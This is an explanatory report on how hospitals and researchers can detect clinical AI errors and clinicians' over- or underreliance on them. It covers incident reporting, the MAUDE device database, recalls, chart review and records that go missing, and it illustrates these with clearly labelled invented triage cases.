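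A hospital could repeat such observations after launch to look for checks that staff have stopped doing, such as the second blood pressure reading that Nurse Okafor skipped in the earlier example. Suppose observers found that nurses repeated the reading for 18 of 20 older patients with back pain before the tool arrived and for 11 of 20 afterwards. Busier shifts might explain the fall, so the observers would need to note how crowded the department was each time and ask the nurses about the readings they skipped.

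## Incident reports and chart review

An auditor has to know that a case exists before interviewing staff about it. Staff can reveal a case by filing an incident report, which describes an error, near miss or harm. If nobody files a report, experts may still find the case through chart review, by reading patients' records following a set protocol.

An invented case shows how easily incident reports and chart review can both miss an AI-related event. A man of 68 with early sepsis comes to the emergency desk at 14:10. He takes a heart drug that slows his pulse, so his pulse looks normal, and the AI tool suggests level 3. Nurse Hale is about to enter level 2 because his skin looks grey, but she sees the 3 and enters that instead. He waits three hours, collapses and spends six days in intensive care before he recovers. Hale relied on a wrong suggestion, but only she knows that she had meant to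 enter level 2.

A report of this case could go to several places in the United States.

| Destination | Who would send it | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's incident system | Any member of staff | Someone sees the wait as an error |
| State or federal authority | The hospital | The event meets the authority's definition of a reportable one |
| Patient safety organisation, which pools reports from many hospitals | The hospital | The hospital chooses to share it |
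| MAUDE, the national database of device problems | Manufacturer, hospital or volunteer | Someone suspects the tool, and the tool counts as a medical device |
| Public AI incident database | Anyone | Someone tells the story publicly |

### Events that hospitals do not record

The intensive care team treats septic patients every week and may see no reason to look up this man's triage level. Hale may never hear what happened to him.

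The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified harm to hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and checked whether the hospitals had recorded it. HHS OIG's 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that incident systems captured 14% of harm events. For 61% of all the events, staff had not thought the event was reportable. HHS OIG's 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals missed about half. Some of the improvement may be due to broader counting, because the later figure includes events that hospitals picked up through other surveillance systems. Staff often said that the missed events were not harm, or that recording them was not standard practice.

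These figures cover harm of every kind. An event involving AI is harder to report correctly because the reporter also has to realise that AI played a part. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, describes simulations in which 75% of physicians failed to catch an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient, and so could not have reported it.

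MedStar's incident system lets staff indicate that a safety problem may involve AI, and Duke Health is adding a similar flag. Ratwani calls the option a "weak solution" because staff may blame something else for a problem the AI caused. In the invented case, a colleague of Hale's might report "long wait, department full" and leave the AI box empty. At Duke, clinicians with knowledge of AI also review some of the reports, and they could check the model log even if the reporter hadn't suspected the tool. But they would need a reason to pick this report from all the others about long waits.

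Late reporting is another problem. *Analysis of incident reports in information systems for patient safety management* (Caroccini, Gonçalves and Bohomol, 2026) examined reports of serious incidents and deaths that Brazilian healthcare organisations had sent to an accreditation body's system. Staff had filed 49.4% of them more than 30 days after the event. By then, Hale might not remember which level she first had in mind, and the hospital might have updated the model.

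### Reports that leave the hospital

Hospitals report few of the harm events they record to anyone outside the hospital. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* followed 94 harm events that hospitals had recorded. Hospitals had to report 15 of them under state rules or those of CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, but reported only five. They also voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. If hospitals record about 51 of every 100 harm events and report 12 of every 94 they record, they report only six or seven of every 100 harm events externally.

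Pennsylvania's state reporting system is unusually large, with more than 326,000 reports in 2025. The agency that runs it, the Patient Safety Authority (2025), searched for reports that mentioned AI and found very few that described it as causing or contributing to an event. In most of the reports that mentioned AI, staff had used it to prevent or detect a problem. For example, software had detected an abnormality on a scan that a person had missed, or had warned that a patient was about to get out of bed. One of the few events to which AI contributed involved a task close to triage. A new AI program for a monitoring device sent staff so many notifications that they were reportedly late to identify an urgent finding.

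The search covered a limited sample and could find only what reporters had written. The Patient Safety Authority points out that reporters may not mention AI or the product's name, and may not know that a device uses AI. It also warns that when a clinician follows a wrong recommendation, the error may go unnoticed until much later. In the invented case, Hale may never learn of her error. The Authority asks reporters to write "AI" in the description, name the software and explain the full context. This would make events easier to find, but only when the reporter already suspects the tool.

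Patient safety organisations send reports on to a national database, where the man's case could be just as hard to find. *NPSD Data Spotlights*, from AHRQ, the federal agency that runs the database, describes a text analysis of 57,234 hospital reports from a single year, randomly sampled from those filed under "other" because they fitted none of the common event types. A report of a patient who waited too long because of a wrong suggestion could easily end up in that category, and a search by event type would miss it.

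### ECRI's call for AI reports

In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, asked clinicians and health systems across the country to report incidents in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or introduced a risk. The request includes errors that someone caught before they reached a patient. ECRI has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical devices since 1972 and has now added a way to report problems with AI tools. Its clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they believe there is a hazard, they also notify the manufacturer.

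In Hale's case, the main advantage would be the investigation. An ECRI engineer could ask the manufacturer how the model handles patients on drugs that slow the pulse, which the triage desk would be unlikely to do. But Hale would still have to suspect the tool and send the report.

ECRI published the call with a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. The 35% is the most informative figure, because finding errors is part of these people's job. Nine percent of respondents reported an AI error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care, which does not mean that 9% of AI errors reach patients. Respondents most often encountered programs that write notes from conversations, so much of the survey may concern documentation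 rather than triage.

### Device reports in MAUDE

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices in MAUDE, its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Importers and hospitals must also report certain events, and anyone else may do so voluntarily. User error can be a factor in a reportable event.

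Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 MAUDE reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. The researchers read each report and classified its most serious consequence.

| Consequence | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard that could cause harm in other circumstances | 175 | 66% |
| Actual harm | 43 | 16% |
| Device failure with no harm or effect on care | 24 | 9% |
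| Near miss | 11 | 4% |
| Effect on the delivery of care only | 8 | 3% |
| Complaint | 5 | 2% |

These counts come from the results section. The abstract swaps the figures for two categories, giving 9% for effects on the delivery of care and 3% for no consequences. Sebin and Karaman Sebin repeat the 9% figure.

The researchers attributed 248 events to the device and 18 to its use. Harm was involved in 10 of the 18 (56%) and 33 of the 248 (13%), so the reported problems with use were about four times as likely to involve harm. Most of the 18 events were not cases of overreliance, so this difference does little to support that concern. In 11, someone made a mistake operating the device, such as choosing the wrong settings or positioning a patient incorrectly. One person, working from home on a small laptop, moved the target of a radiotherapy plan with an accidental click. Six of the other seven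 involved people using a heart monitor bought for home use. Five of them were having heart attacks when the device reported a normal rhythm. It was designed to detect irregular rhythms, not heart attacks, and a normal rhythm does not rule out a heart attack. None of the examples in the article describes a clinician who accepted a wrong urgency level.

The fourfold difference may also come partly from which events people report. Manufacturers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they may never hear about a user's mistake unless it causes harm. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports and had an interest in how readers would interpret them. One manufacturer called an event a use error and wrote, "The system and software functioned as designed."

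A single mammography device accounted for 184 of the reports, most about mechanical faults such as moving parts or scans that stopped midway. The search also covered software that looks for blocked arteries in the brain, a common form of imaging triage. The FDA had warned that clinicians might not understand what this software was for, but the researchers found no reports about it. Clinicians may have used it safely, or they may have missed problems or not reported them.

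### Separating the AI's part from the rest

Later studies used more reports but had similar difficulties. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them (63%). The article states that fewer than five devices were responsible for more than 98% of the reports, but in its own table the four most frequently reported product types add up to only 776 (82%).

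Many of the reports lacked basic facts. None gave the event's location, 32% had no date, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. Two events were classified as deaths in the database, but both reports indicated that the device was not responsible. Babic and colleagues distinguish among deaths during a device's use, deaths caused by the device, and deaths caused by its AI.

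*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) tried to determine whether AI had played a part in the events described in 429 reports. It had potentially done so in 108 (25%), though these are not confirmed AI errors, and another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. A third study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 489 reported events for 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

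Even with good information, someone reporting the case of the man with sepsis would struggle to isolate the AI's part in his collapse. The model calculated his triage level from a normal pulse, as designed, so the manufacturer might find no malfunction. The hospital had not given the model his list of medicines. Hale set aside her own correct judgement, and the department was too full to see level 3 patients promptly. A different decision about any of these might have prevented the collapse, but the form may require a single main cause.

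### Recalls

Researchers can compare recalls, in which manufacturers remove or correct devices because of a problem, with lists of authorised AI devices to calculate the share of listed products affected. The lists may be incomplete, because the FDA does not definitively report which devices use machine learning. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, reports that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices (4.8%). The most commonly reported problems concerned how people used the software, or their failure to use it as the manufacturer expected. These problems affected 12 recalled devices, while 11 had problems with the software's operation and 10 with its output. These numbers are too close to establish that use was the main problem.

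MedTech Dive reports on a study of 950 devices that found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A hospital could use this timing to decide when to watch a new tool most closely. The percentage of products recalled doesn't measure the risk to a patient, because a recalled tool used in one clinic counts the same as one used in 500 hospitals. Overreliance on a tool may also not trigger a recall if the software works as its manufacturer intended.

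### Why a count gives no rate

It would be wrong to conclude from the 266 reports that AI devices harm patients 16% of the time. That figure is the share of reports that involved harm, and MAUDE does not record how often people used the devices without a problem. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart devices that do not use AI, gives the same warning about its own MAUDE percentages. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

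reports = occasions of use × chance of an event on each occasion × share of events reported

To estimate how often a triage tool contributes to harm from incident reports, an auditor needs both the number of visits and an estimate of how many events go unreported. Suppose two hospitals each use a triage tool for 100,000 visits and file six reports about it. In the first, the tool contributes to 120 harmful delays and staff report 5% of them. In the second, it contributes to 12 and staff report half. The first hospital has ten times as many harmful delays, but both have the same number of reports per visit.

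The number of reports may also rise because a hospital is getting safer. If Duke's new flag leads staff to report problems they used to ignore, the count will go up even if the AI causes less harm than before.

### A nurse who refused

Public databases can contain events that no official system has published, but their coverage depends largely on what journalists and volunteers find. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near harm from AI, includes a near miss at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. The entry's only source is Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), published a few years after the near miss.

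Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department when the system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for possible sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter and warned that the patient's failing kidneys could not cope with so much fluid, which might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and told him to go ahead, but he refused. A doctor overheard them and ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead.

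This is one nurse's account, and the hospital declined to comment on the case. If it is accurate, an alert log could mislead an auditor, who might find a sepsis alert without the fluids that the protocol required and count it as underreliance. The danger came from the treatment that staff attached to the alert, so the alert may even have been right about sepsis. The woman came to no reported harm, so the hospital may not have been required to report anything. The invented case would enter the same database only if the man, his family or Hale spoke publicly about it.

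### What an AI incident report should contain

In September 2026, Sebin and Karaman Sebin proposed a set of fields for AI incident reports. The right-hand column gives the entries for the man with sepsis.

| Field | Invented case |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Triage tool 4.1 |
| Intended use | Suggest an urgency level to a nurse |
| Clinical setting | Emergency desk, 19 patients waiting |
| State of the inputs | Pulse 84; list of medicines not available to the model |
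| Output and uncertainty | Level 3; risk of intensive care just below the threshold for level 2 |
| User response | Nurse intended to enter 2, saw the suggestion and entered 3 |
| Downstream action | Patient waited three hours |
| Severity | Six days in intensive care, then recovery |
| Affected subgroup | Patients on drugs that slow the pulse |
| Corrective action | Give the model the list of medicines |
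| Recurrence | Two similar cases found |
| Exposure denominator, where definable | 8,200 suggestions displayed that month |

The user response is the most useful field for studying reliance and the hardest to fill in. The hospital's software can supply the product version and the output, but only Hale can say what she intended to enter. If the form only has a box for "followed" or "overrode", her case will look the same as that of a nurse who had chosen level 3 independently. The field should therefore record separately what the clinician thought before seeing the output, what the output was and what the clinician then did. Hale may also be reluctant to report abandoning a correct judgement, especially if her manager reads the reports.

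By counting the suggestions displayed, a hospital could calculate the rate of reported events per suggestion, though the true rate could be much higher. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe their wider set of safety controls as untested. Staff may also abandon a twelve-field form in the middle of a shift. A hospital could fill in the technical fields automatically from the model log and ask the reporter only the questions that require a person to answer.

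### Chart review in Kenyan clinics

In chart review, reviewers choose the records themselves instead of relying on someone to file a report, so they know how many they examined and can calculate how often they found a problem. The best example for AI advice comes from outside hospitals. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of 1,469 visits to 16 Penda Health primary-care clinics between July and September 2024. The visits took place before the randomised trial of AI Consult, when clinicians were using an earlier version that gave advice only when they clicked a button.

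The researchers drew a random sample, balanced by patients' ages, from visits in which the clinician had asked for the tool's fullest advice. For each visit, they had the clinician's first note, the AI's response and the final note. They recruited 30 Kenyan physicians, trained them for half a day and tested them on 30 records that four senior reviewers had already scored. Each physician then reviewed batches of records with access to national guidelines. A second physician, who did not know the first physician's scores, reviewed a random 10% of the records.

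The reviewers judged that the AI had given actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%, 95% confidence interval 6.5% to 9.3%). They considered 37 of these a major safety concern and 78 a minor one. The clinician appeared to have adopted the harmful advice in 67 visits (fully in 25 and partly in 42) and did not act on it in the other 48.

Penda's quality team checked later records and incident reports for the visits with harmful advice and found that the advice had harmed no patients. An auditor who waited for reports of harm would therefore have missed the 67 cases, even though an incorrect prescription that leaves one patient unharmed can injure another.

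The review also found 420 visits in which clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan from their first note, although the AI had given helpful guidance in 362 of them. Incident systems are particularly unlikely to detect this underreliance, because clinicians who ignore good advice seldom think of the result as an AI incident.

### Whether a matching note proves copying

Reviewers attributed a change to the AI if it differed from the clinician's first note and matched something specific in the AI's response. The rule is clear enough for 30 people to apply in the same way, but it cannot establish what caused a change. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician may have had an idea before clicking the button but not yet typed it. For example, a clinician already planning to prescribe an antibiotic might write "cough, fever", click for advice, and then enter the prescription.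 If the AI had recommended the same antibiotic, reviewers following the rule would attribute the prescription to the AI.

Some of the harmful advice may have matched the final note because the clinician's first note already said the same thing. When the researchers looked again at cases rated as major concerns, most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already entered. A clinician who changed nothing after such a response would seem to have adopted harmful advice, even though the mistake did not come from the AI. The AI's failure to correct the mistake is still a safety problem.

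This weakens one of the article's most striking conclusions, that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%). The 58% is 67 of the 115 harmful responses. The 22% appears to be the 118 visits in which the AI helped to reduce the risk, out of 547 in which the first note contained a safety concern. Clinicians had to change the note to count as following beneficial advice, but in some of the harmful cases they counted as following the advice if they did nothing. The percentages therefore do not show that clinicians preferred bad advice. The abstract also describes the risk in all 118 visits as "fully mitigated", but according to the results, it was fully mitigated in 67 and partly in 51.

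An unusual match between the AI's output and the final note is much stronger evidence of copying than a common one. In one response, the AI misread "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". If that phrase had appeared in the final note, copying would have been almost the only plausible explanation. A matching recommendation of paracetamol for a fever is very weak evidence, because most clinicians would recommend it anyway. Auditors can search final notes for the AI's distinctive mistakes and wording, but this will identify only the most careless copying.

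A comparison with hidden outputs, like the one in Penda's later study of AI Consult, would give a better estimate for ordinary advice. Agweyu and colleagues had no such comparison group.

A triage chart gives reviewers even less information, because it usually has no first version for comparison. From the chart of the man with sepsis, they could conclude that level 3 was too low, but they could not tell that Hale had changed her mind.

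### When reviewers disagree

The reliability of a chart review depends on its reviewers' judgement. In the Kenyan study, one physician on a panel of 30 raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. That physician may have received a batch with more dangerous advice, or may have been stricter than the others. It is hard to know which, because only 10% of records received a second opinion.

Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, had two physicians review each of 300 records from ambulance crews who had treated children in cardiac arrest, so this evidence also comes from outside hospitals. Reviewers had to reach at least 80% agreement in training before working independently, and they resolved every later disagreement by discussion. They agreed more closely about incorrect doses of adrenaline (a score of 0.96) than about delays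 of ten minutes or more in giving it (0.85). Disagreements often arose when the delay was close to ten minutes and the crew had chosen to drive quickly to hospital instead of treating the child at the scene.

The score was Gwet's AC1, which the researchers chose because kappa can be misleadingly low when a problem is rare. Suppose two reviewers each read 100 charts. Both find a serious error in the same two, each finds one in two charts that the other considers safe, and they agree that the remaining 94 are safe. They agree on 96%, and each has flagged 4% of the charts. Kappa assumes that chance alone would produce 92.3% agreement, while AC1 assumes 7.7%:

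kappa = (0.960 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923) = 0.48

AC1 = (0.960 − 0.077) ÷ (1 − 0.077) = 0.96

The high AC1 comes mainly from the 94 safe charts, and the reviewers agreed on only two of the six charts that either of them flagged. Neither score gives these counts, so an audit should report them along with the score.

For missed sepsis, reviewers will probably agree on when the patient received antibiotics, since the record contains a time. They are likely to disagree more often about whether a nurse should have recognised the illness at triage. Trujillo and colleagues used a language model to extract facts such as times and doses from the records, then applied fixed rules to decide whether there had been an error. This method found 98% of the delays that the physicians had identified, but only 69% of the delays it flagged were real. A hospital could use such a tool to choose which charts reviewers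 read, and leave them to assess the nurse's judgement.

### Hiding the outcome from reviewers

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. A reviewer who knows that the man spent six days in intensive care may read "looks grey" as an obvious warning. If the man had gone home that evening, the reviewer might not have noticed the phrase. This bias can make a nurse who followed the AI look more careless than she was and the AI's suggestion look worse.

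Reviewing the chart in stages reduces the problem. The reviewer first sees only the information available at 14:10, without the tool's suggestion or Hale's decision, and writes down a triage level. The auditor then reveals the suggestion and the level Hale entered, and asks whether each was reasonable. The reviewer records those answers before learning what happened to the man and judging whether the delay harmed him. Including charts of patients who recovered without trouble makes it harder for the reviewer to guess the outcome from a chart's selection.

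Staged review cannot remove hindsight that is already in the record. A doctor who wrote a note after the man collapsed might have described him as "clearly septic on arrival", and a nurse might have added details from memory. Auditors can use the audit log to find when staff wrote each entry and leave out anything added after the triage decision. But the remaining record may be very short and may not include Hale's impression that the man looked grey.

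## What hospital records leave out

Much of the evidence about how clinicians use AI never enters a record. Rule and colleagues found that 22 of the 102 articles in their 2022 review acknowledged missing activity outside the EHR, and 15 called for qualitative methods to explain the context and motives behind the logged work. Other evidence is saved to a server, but by the time an auditor asks for it, it has been overwritten, deleted or stored where the hospital can't access it.

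### First judgements

An audit would count Nurse Hale's change from level 2 to the AI's level 3 as ordinary agreement, because the hospital never recorded her first judgement.

The problem is worse if the triage screen opens with the AI's level already selected. A nurse who clicks "next" without reading it leaves the same entry as one who considers all five levels and settles on that one. *Documented but Not Demonstrably Performed*, an audit of nutrition screening in hospital patients with diabetes, had a similar problem. The data contained a number for every item on the form but no entry times or audit trail. Empty fields may have defaulted to zero, so the researchers could not distinguish an item that a nurse had scored zero from one that nobody had completed. They used indirect signs, such as totals that did not add up, to infer that nurses had skipped items. Before calculating agreement,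 an auditor of AI triage should find out whether the level field opens blank.

Hospital records sometimes contain indirect evidence of a clinician's first judgement. If a nurse requests an ECG at 09:12 and the AI's triage level appears at 09:13, she was probably worried about the patient's heart before she saw the level. But a nurse who thought the patient looked well would have had nothing to request, so this evidence mostly reveals first judgements that the patient was sick.

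### Glances

Suppose Nurse Silva opens her ward's patient list to look up a phone number, notices a risk score of 82 beside bed 9 and walks over to check on the patient. The audit log shows that she opened the list, as she did 40 other times that day, and that she entered vital signs for bed 9 seven minutes later. An auditor would probably take this for a routine check and underestimate the score's influence. If she had not noticed the score and had gone to bed 9 because the patient rang, the log would contain the same entries.

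At Duke, nurses see the sepsis model's coloured cards in a separate web application. One nurse told Sandhu that a quick glance gave her an idea of what she was getting into. Another described going on to read the patient's complaint, history, blood results and notes. The EHR's audit log would record that reading but not the glance that prompted it. An auditor without the application's own log might conclude that the nurse had identified the patient from the chart alone.

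Researchers can record glances with eye-tracking equipment. *Clinicians' Visual Attention During Suicide Screening Encounters* used eye-tracking goggles in a simulated outpatient visit because a screen-mounted tracker would have missed how doctors divided their attention between the screen and the patient. The study analysed only a few cases. Goggles are hardly practical for every shift at a triage desk. In the London simulation, physicians who looked more often at the AI screen did not clearly follow the AI more.

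AI can also influence clinicians who never look at its output. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes the deployment that cut a median time for head scans from 512 minutes to 19. The radiologists did not know that the software had reordered their worklist. If an auditor had interviewed them, they could have honestly denied using AI to decide which scan to read next.

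### Phone calls and bedside talk

A doctor may act on an AI output that only a colleague has seen. Suppose a Duke nurse sees a patient's red card in the sepsis application and phones the senior emergency doctor. He tells a junior doctor, "They're worried about bed 15," and she orders antibiotics. The EHR lists the order under her name, but she has never opened the application. An auditor comparing clinicians who saw the output with those who did not would therefore put her in the second group and understate the model's effect.

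A record of a call also does not show that the person treating the patient heard about the risk. One emergency doctor told Sandhu that he, the junior doctor and the nurses each made their own rounds, and that finding the others to pass on a warning would be burdensome. A rapid response nurse said she sometimes waited an hour or two to reach a doctor who was busy with other patients.

Hospitals sometimes add a form to capture these exchanges. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where an automated alert prompted the bedside nurse to complete a second screen. A score of 4 or more triggered a bedside huddle. In the first group of patients, nurses completed 503 screens in response to 895 alerts, and 40 of those screens scored 4 or more.

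The other 392 alerts (44%) have no completed screen. Some nurses may have missed the alert, while others may have discussed the child with a doctor in person and seen no point in filling in a form. An auditor who treated every missing screen as an ignored alert would count both as underreliance. Of the 92 nurses on the unit who answered a survey, 45% felt that the process had changed patients' care. The screening scores alone could not confirm this, because they do not include what anyone said in the huddle.

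### The reasons clinicians give for overrides

Auditors often treat an override reason as the clinician's own explanation. The most careful check of such reasons was done outside hospitals, on drug warnings, not AI. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied 36 primary-care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals, where prescribers who overrode a serious drug interaction warning had to choose a reason from a menu. They randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often. They judged 338 of the 496 overrides clinically appropriate, then checked the reasons against the patients' records.

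| Reason chosen | Overrides checked | Supported by the record |
|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | 121 | 43 (35.5%) |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | 78 | 63 (80.8%) |
| "Other", with no explanation typed | 80 | 70 (87.5%) had a possible reason in the notes |

Prescribers who chose "other" usually had a plausible reason, but those who promised to monitor usually did not follow through. An auditor who trusted specific reasons and dismissed vague ones would have misjudged many of them. The figures probably exaggerate the problem for prescribers in general, since the sample consisted of those who overrode the most. A missing test also does not prove that a doctor was insincere, because she may have meant to order it and forgotten.

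Hospital data can be even less informative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined millions of overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% and "physician approved override" for 43.3%. The second doesn't explain why the alert was overridden, so about 81% of the overrides had no explanation. Staff typed their own text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which covered inpatients at one hospital, the most common reason was a promise to monitor (33%), the type of reason that proved least reliable in Boston.

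An auditor can check some reasons for dismissing a triage alert against other records, such as Nurse Marsh's "already being treated", but not a reason such as "patient looks well". If most nurses choose that reason because it comes first in the menu, a hospital could spend months investigating why its model flags healthy patients when the problem is that nurses aren't reading the alerts.

A record of an override can also leave out that the advice worked. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, analysed an alert from a randomised trial in 15 primary-care clinics. The alert appeared when a physician opened the record of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, and it recommended a medicine and a blood test. Physicians overrode 59.6% of the alerts and deferred another 14.6%. They signed only about a third of the orders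 they placed from within the alert.

In the trial, orders matching the recommendations were more common in the alert group (49.9%) than in the control group (34.6%), whose physicians never saw the alerts. An auditor with only the alert clicks would miss this difference and conclude that physicians mostly rejected the advice. Samal and colleagues infer that the alert may have influenced orders that physicians placed elsewhere in the EHR, perhaps after talking to the patient. They also suggest that some physicians deferred alerts because deferring, unlike overriding, did not require a reason.

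### Reassurance when no alert fires

At 02:00, a ward nurse finds that a man recovering from hip surgery has a mild fever. She thinks about phoning the doctor, but her phone shows no sepsis alert, so she decides to check him again at 06:00. The model had given him a score of 57, just below the alert threshold of 60. The chart shows his temperature and a four-hour gap before the next check, but not that the lack of an alert influenced her decision. If he has sepsis, an audit of responses to alerts will miss his case.

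TREWS sent no alert in 93% of the encounters it screened. Those encounters would include any in which the absence of an alert falsely reassured clinicians, and all those in which nobody thought about the system.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which medical students overlooked 28.7% more prescribing errors when software failed to warn them than when they had no software. Correct warnings reduced errors by 58.8%. The students apparently searched less carefully because they expected the software to catch mistakes. It is unknown how much experienced nurses would do the same on a ward, but a hospital that counted only responses to alerts would record the benefit of correct warnings and not the errors missed when no warning appeared.

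A reassuring result on the screen is easier to study than an alert that never fires. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which 11 radiologists read each X-ray an average of 1.5 seconds faster with AI. They saved time only on X-rays that the AI had marked as negative. This is consistent with radiologists searching less after a negative result, although only four of the 65 teleradiologists in the survey described earlier admitted doing so. The faster reading does not show that they missed anything, since a radiologist may need less time to confirm that a normal X-ray is normal.

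Some doctors openly describe this kind of reliance. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, which is set outside hospitals, one said that when an X-ray was clearly normal, "we can discharge the patient much faster". Another recognised that some patients might have to return if both the AI and the clinician missed something. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. A triage audit limited to high scores and alerts would leave out the outputs most likely to produce this bias.

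Even a clinician who remembers that no warning came may not know why. One emergency doctor told Sandhu that at least two of his patients had gone to intensive care without his receiving a call from Sepsis Watch. The model may have scored them too low, perhaps because its data were old, as in Bern, or the nurse may not have called despite a high score. The model log could show which of these happened, but not whether the doctor had been less watchful because nobody phoned.

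### AI tools the hospital does not run

On another night, Dr Reyes is unsure about a 58-year-old woman with jaw pain. The hospital's triage tool suggests level 3. Reyes describes the case, without naming the patient, to a chatbot on her own phone. The chatbot mentions that jaw pain can be a sign of a heart attack, and she enters level 2. The hospital's records make it look as if she overrode the AI using her own judgement, when she actually relied on a different AI. If the chatbot had been wrong, nobody investigating the error would know to ask about it.

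Surveys suggest that AI use among clinicians is common, but they do not measure well how many clinicians use chatbots their employers don't know about. Noori and colleagues cite a survey in which 48% of clinicians across 109 countries used AI in their work. In a survey of 2,108 family doctors in the UK, reported in December 2025 by the Nuffield Trust, an independent health think tank, 28% used AI at work. That figure comes from outside hospitals. Both percentages include tools that employers provided, and clinicians whose employers forbid chatbots have a reason not to mention using them.

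An auditor who suspected that Reyes had used a chatbot could look in three places.

| Record | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital network log | A device connected to the chatbot's site at 02:10 | The encrypted question and answer, or any connection over mobile data |
| Chatbot company's account history | The question, the answer and the time | The patient's identity, if Reyes left it out, or what she did next |
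| EHR audit log | Which patient's record Reyes had open | That she was consulting a chatbot |

Even together, these records would show only that the times matched. The hospital would normally need Reyes's help to see the history of her personal account, and she may have deleted it. Medical question-answering apps raise the same problem, although an app that the hospital buys and connects to staff logins can keep a record for each user. A hospital will learn more about the use of personal tools by asking staff, provided it does not punish them for answering.

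Unrecorded chatbot use can also distort a comparison. During a silent period, an auditor assumes that nurses work without AI. If some of them consult a chatbot, the "unassisted" group has had AI advice, and the hospital's own tool may appear to help less than it does.

Departments sometimes connect AI tools to the EHR without much central control. Balonis (2026), in *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question*, describes tools that read patients' records through a shared service account, a software login that handles many people's requests. One log records the account, another records the request, and the vendor holds its own data. No single record identifies the person who made the request. Balonis is an executive at Kiteworks, a data security company, and has an interest in publicizing the problem, but any auditor who has to join these logs would face it.

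### Records that exist but cannot be used

Suppose a woman waits three hours at a hospital in March, and in November her family complains about the triage decision. Her daughter remembers the nurse looking at "a computer score". The auditor finds that the hospital once had most of the evidence but no longer does.

Each new run of the model overwrote the previous score in the EHR, so the only score left is from the day the woman went home. The auditor considers running the model again on the data from March, but it appears in the log only as "sepsis model", and the vendor released an update in June. If the current version gave a different score, the auditor would not know whether the difference came from the update or from a blood result that arrived after the decision.

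The vendor keeps a separate log of which explanation appeared on the screen, but its contract with the hospital does not mention access to that log, and the vendor deletes entries after 90 days. If the hospital waits for a complaint before it looks for records, its own audit log may also be gone. Amroze and colleagues note that some sites keep logs for only a limited period, and they recommend planning for the use of log data before a study begins.

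Finally, the hospital sends the family a copy of the woman's medical record, which contains no AI score. Hospitals decide which documents make up the legal medical record, the official version they release on request, and they may store AI outputs elsewhere. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* explains that ordinary users cannot see the EHR's audit trail but lawyers can use it in malpractice cases. A court could therefore learn the minute a nurse opened a page but not the risk score the page displayed.

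Records that still exist can be slow to retrieve. In a 2026 Kiteworks survey of 459 security, compliance and technology professionals, half said they could not produce a complete record of AI access to data within one business day, and only 17% said they could do so within an hour. The figures are self-reported, and Balonis uses them to support an argument that favours his company's business.

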